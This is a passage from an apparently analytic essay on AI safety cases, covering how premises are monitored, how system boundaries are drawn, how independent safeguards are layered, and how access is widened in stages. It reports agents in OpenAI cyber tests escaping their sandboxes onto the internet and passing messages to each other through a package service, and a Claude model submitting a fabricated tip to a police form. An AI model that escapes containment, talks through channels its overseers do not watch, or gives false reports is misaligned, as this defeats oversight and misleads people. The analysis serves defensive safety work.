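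The rule also applies to OpenAI's cyber tests. The claim that running them with the filters off can't hurt outsiders depends on at least containment and observation. On paper, the sandbox might have earned Moderate for containment, the grade for a safeguard that is documented and plausible but not fully validated. In late May, staff saw agents on the internet, which lowers the grade to Absent. The July repair didn't seal the sandbox, so the containment grade and the limit on the claim stayed the same. More test runs or better records wouldn't have changed them. Cutting off the sandboxes raises the containment grade, but observation then needs attention, because OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors didn't cover these tests.

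The rule is better at rejecting claims than approving them, because small doubts about many premises add up even when no single premise is weak. Singh and colleagues accept that their grades aren't probabilities and that a full set of Strong grades doesn't prove the claim. The rule is still useful for deciding what to repair first, since improving anything other than the weakest evidence doesn't raise the limit.

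### Failures that nobody listed

One objection to premise monitors is that they cover only the premises somebody thought of. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in which Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description. A spam filter stopped the tip from reaching investigators.

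The model's instructions had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't cover ordinary forms. Monitoring for every item on that list could have found no violations. Anthropic could add forms to the list, but the next problem might involve a chat window or a booking page.

It would be safer to list what the agent may do and block everything else. This is also a closed-world assumption, but it concerns permissions, and software can enforce it. If the list is incomplete, the agent fails to do something useful, whereas an incomplete list of hazards lets it do something harmful. This approach can severely limit an agent whose job is to use the open web, and the permissions may still be too broad, as permission to submit forms would have allowed the false tip.

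Some monitors don't need a list of hazards. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) proposes one with two layers. The first flags inputs unlike those the system learned from. The second shows what is happening inside the system to an operator, who can then judge whether it is failing or coping well with something new. Flagging every unfamiliar input would cause many false alarms, because a good system can handle many such inputs. The proposal assumes secure surroundings and reliable infrastructure, so it doesn't cover several of the failures in the table. General security monitoring has a better record here, at least at AISI, where it caught the agents even though nobody had predicted what they would do to GitHub.

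### Where the system ends

A more fundamental objection is that nobody can say in advance what the safety case is about. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a system boundary around the parts of the world they are responsible for, usually the ones they control, and treat the rest as the environment. A boundary that is too small leaves some risks unaddressed, while one that is too big makes the engineers answer for risks they can't control. Long argues that applying these methods to advanced AI quickly runs into unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, a field that studies what agents are and how they reason.

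The Hugging Face breach shows how hard the boundary can be to draw. Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, asks what the agent was in that incident. It might have been the model's weights, one running copy, a copy with its memory and tools, or the whole group that communicated through the package service. Each answer suggests a different repair. OpenAI had drawn its boundary around single runs and treated the package service as part of the environment. Once agents were leaving messages there, the service worked more like a shared memory. A capable agent can therefore change what belongs inside the boundary, possibly through a flaw nobody knew about.

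Long also notes that safety engineers usually focus on harm from intended use and leave out deliberate attacks. That division is hard to maintain when the agent itself attacks its surroundings while doing its assigned job.

The objection is strongest for agents that work on the open internet, where almost anything could become part of the system. It is weaker for a fixed test on machines with no outside connection, because the developer can check that the machines are isolated without a theory of agency. For cases in between, the developer can treat the system's boundary as another premise and monitor it. In the OpenAI tests, this premise would be "no run affects another run", and the first message between agents would show that the boundary was wrong. This only partly answers Long's objection, because the developer can monitor only the channels they know about.

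### Arguments that survive a failed premise

Since some failures will escape every monitor, a safety case shouldn't depend on catching them all. One precaution is to limit the harm that can follow when a premise fails. In the hypothetical customer-support example, the company could let the agent open only the record for the ticket it is working on. A page fetcher, or a route nobody had imagined, could then leak one customer's details but not the whole database. A reviewer can check for such limits by assuming in turn that each premise the case depends on is false and working out how much harm could follow.

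Adding layers of protection also helps, but only if they fail independently. Suppose each of two barriers fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If a shared cause also disables both once in 500 attempts, they fail together about once in 480, roughly twenty times as often. Singh and colleagues warn about controls that share a sensor, a clock or a source of authority. One of their examples is an emergency stop whose command waits in the same blocked queue as every other command. Two monitors that both rely on a model's written reasoning also share a weakness, so pairing either one with a network counter would be better than pairing them with each other.

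Developers can also widen access in stages. By the rule of three, $n$ sessions without harm put an upper limit of about $3/n$ on the rate of harm. If a developer then allows ten times as many sessions, up to 30 harmful ones would still be consistent with the evidence, compared with up to six if it only doubles the number. Doubling from 1,000 sessions still reaches a million in ten steps. The calculation holds only while new users resemble the old ones, so it helps to change one thing at a time. Singh and colleagues want developers to state, at each stage, which new assumption they are testing and which controls they have added.

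The same approach can work during training, which is when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

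For premises that nobody can measure well, a developer can set an expiry date, on which the claim lapses unless someone renews it with fresh evidence. This is stricter than a scheduled review. Under OpenAI's six-monthly reassessment, described in Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the old report stands if the company decides that it needs no update.

Six months also looks long for premises about capability. Anthropic's premise that no single release would bring a dramatic improvement lasted about two months, so under a six-month expiry it could have stayed in force for about four months after it failed. A two-month expiry would be safer, but staff would have to renew the same claims six times a year, and some would probably start copying the previous version.
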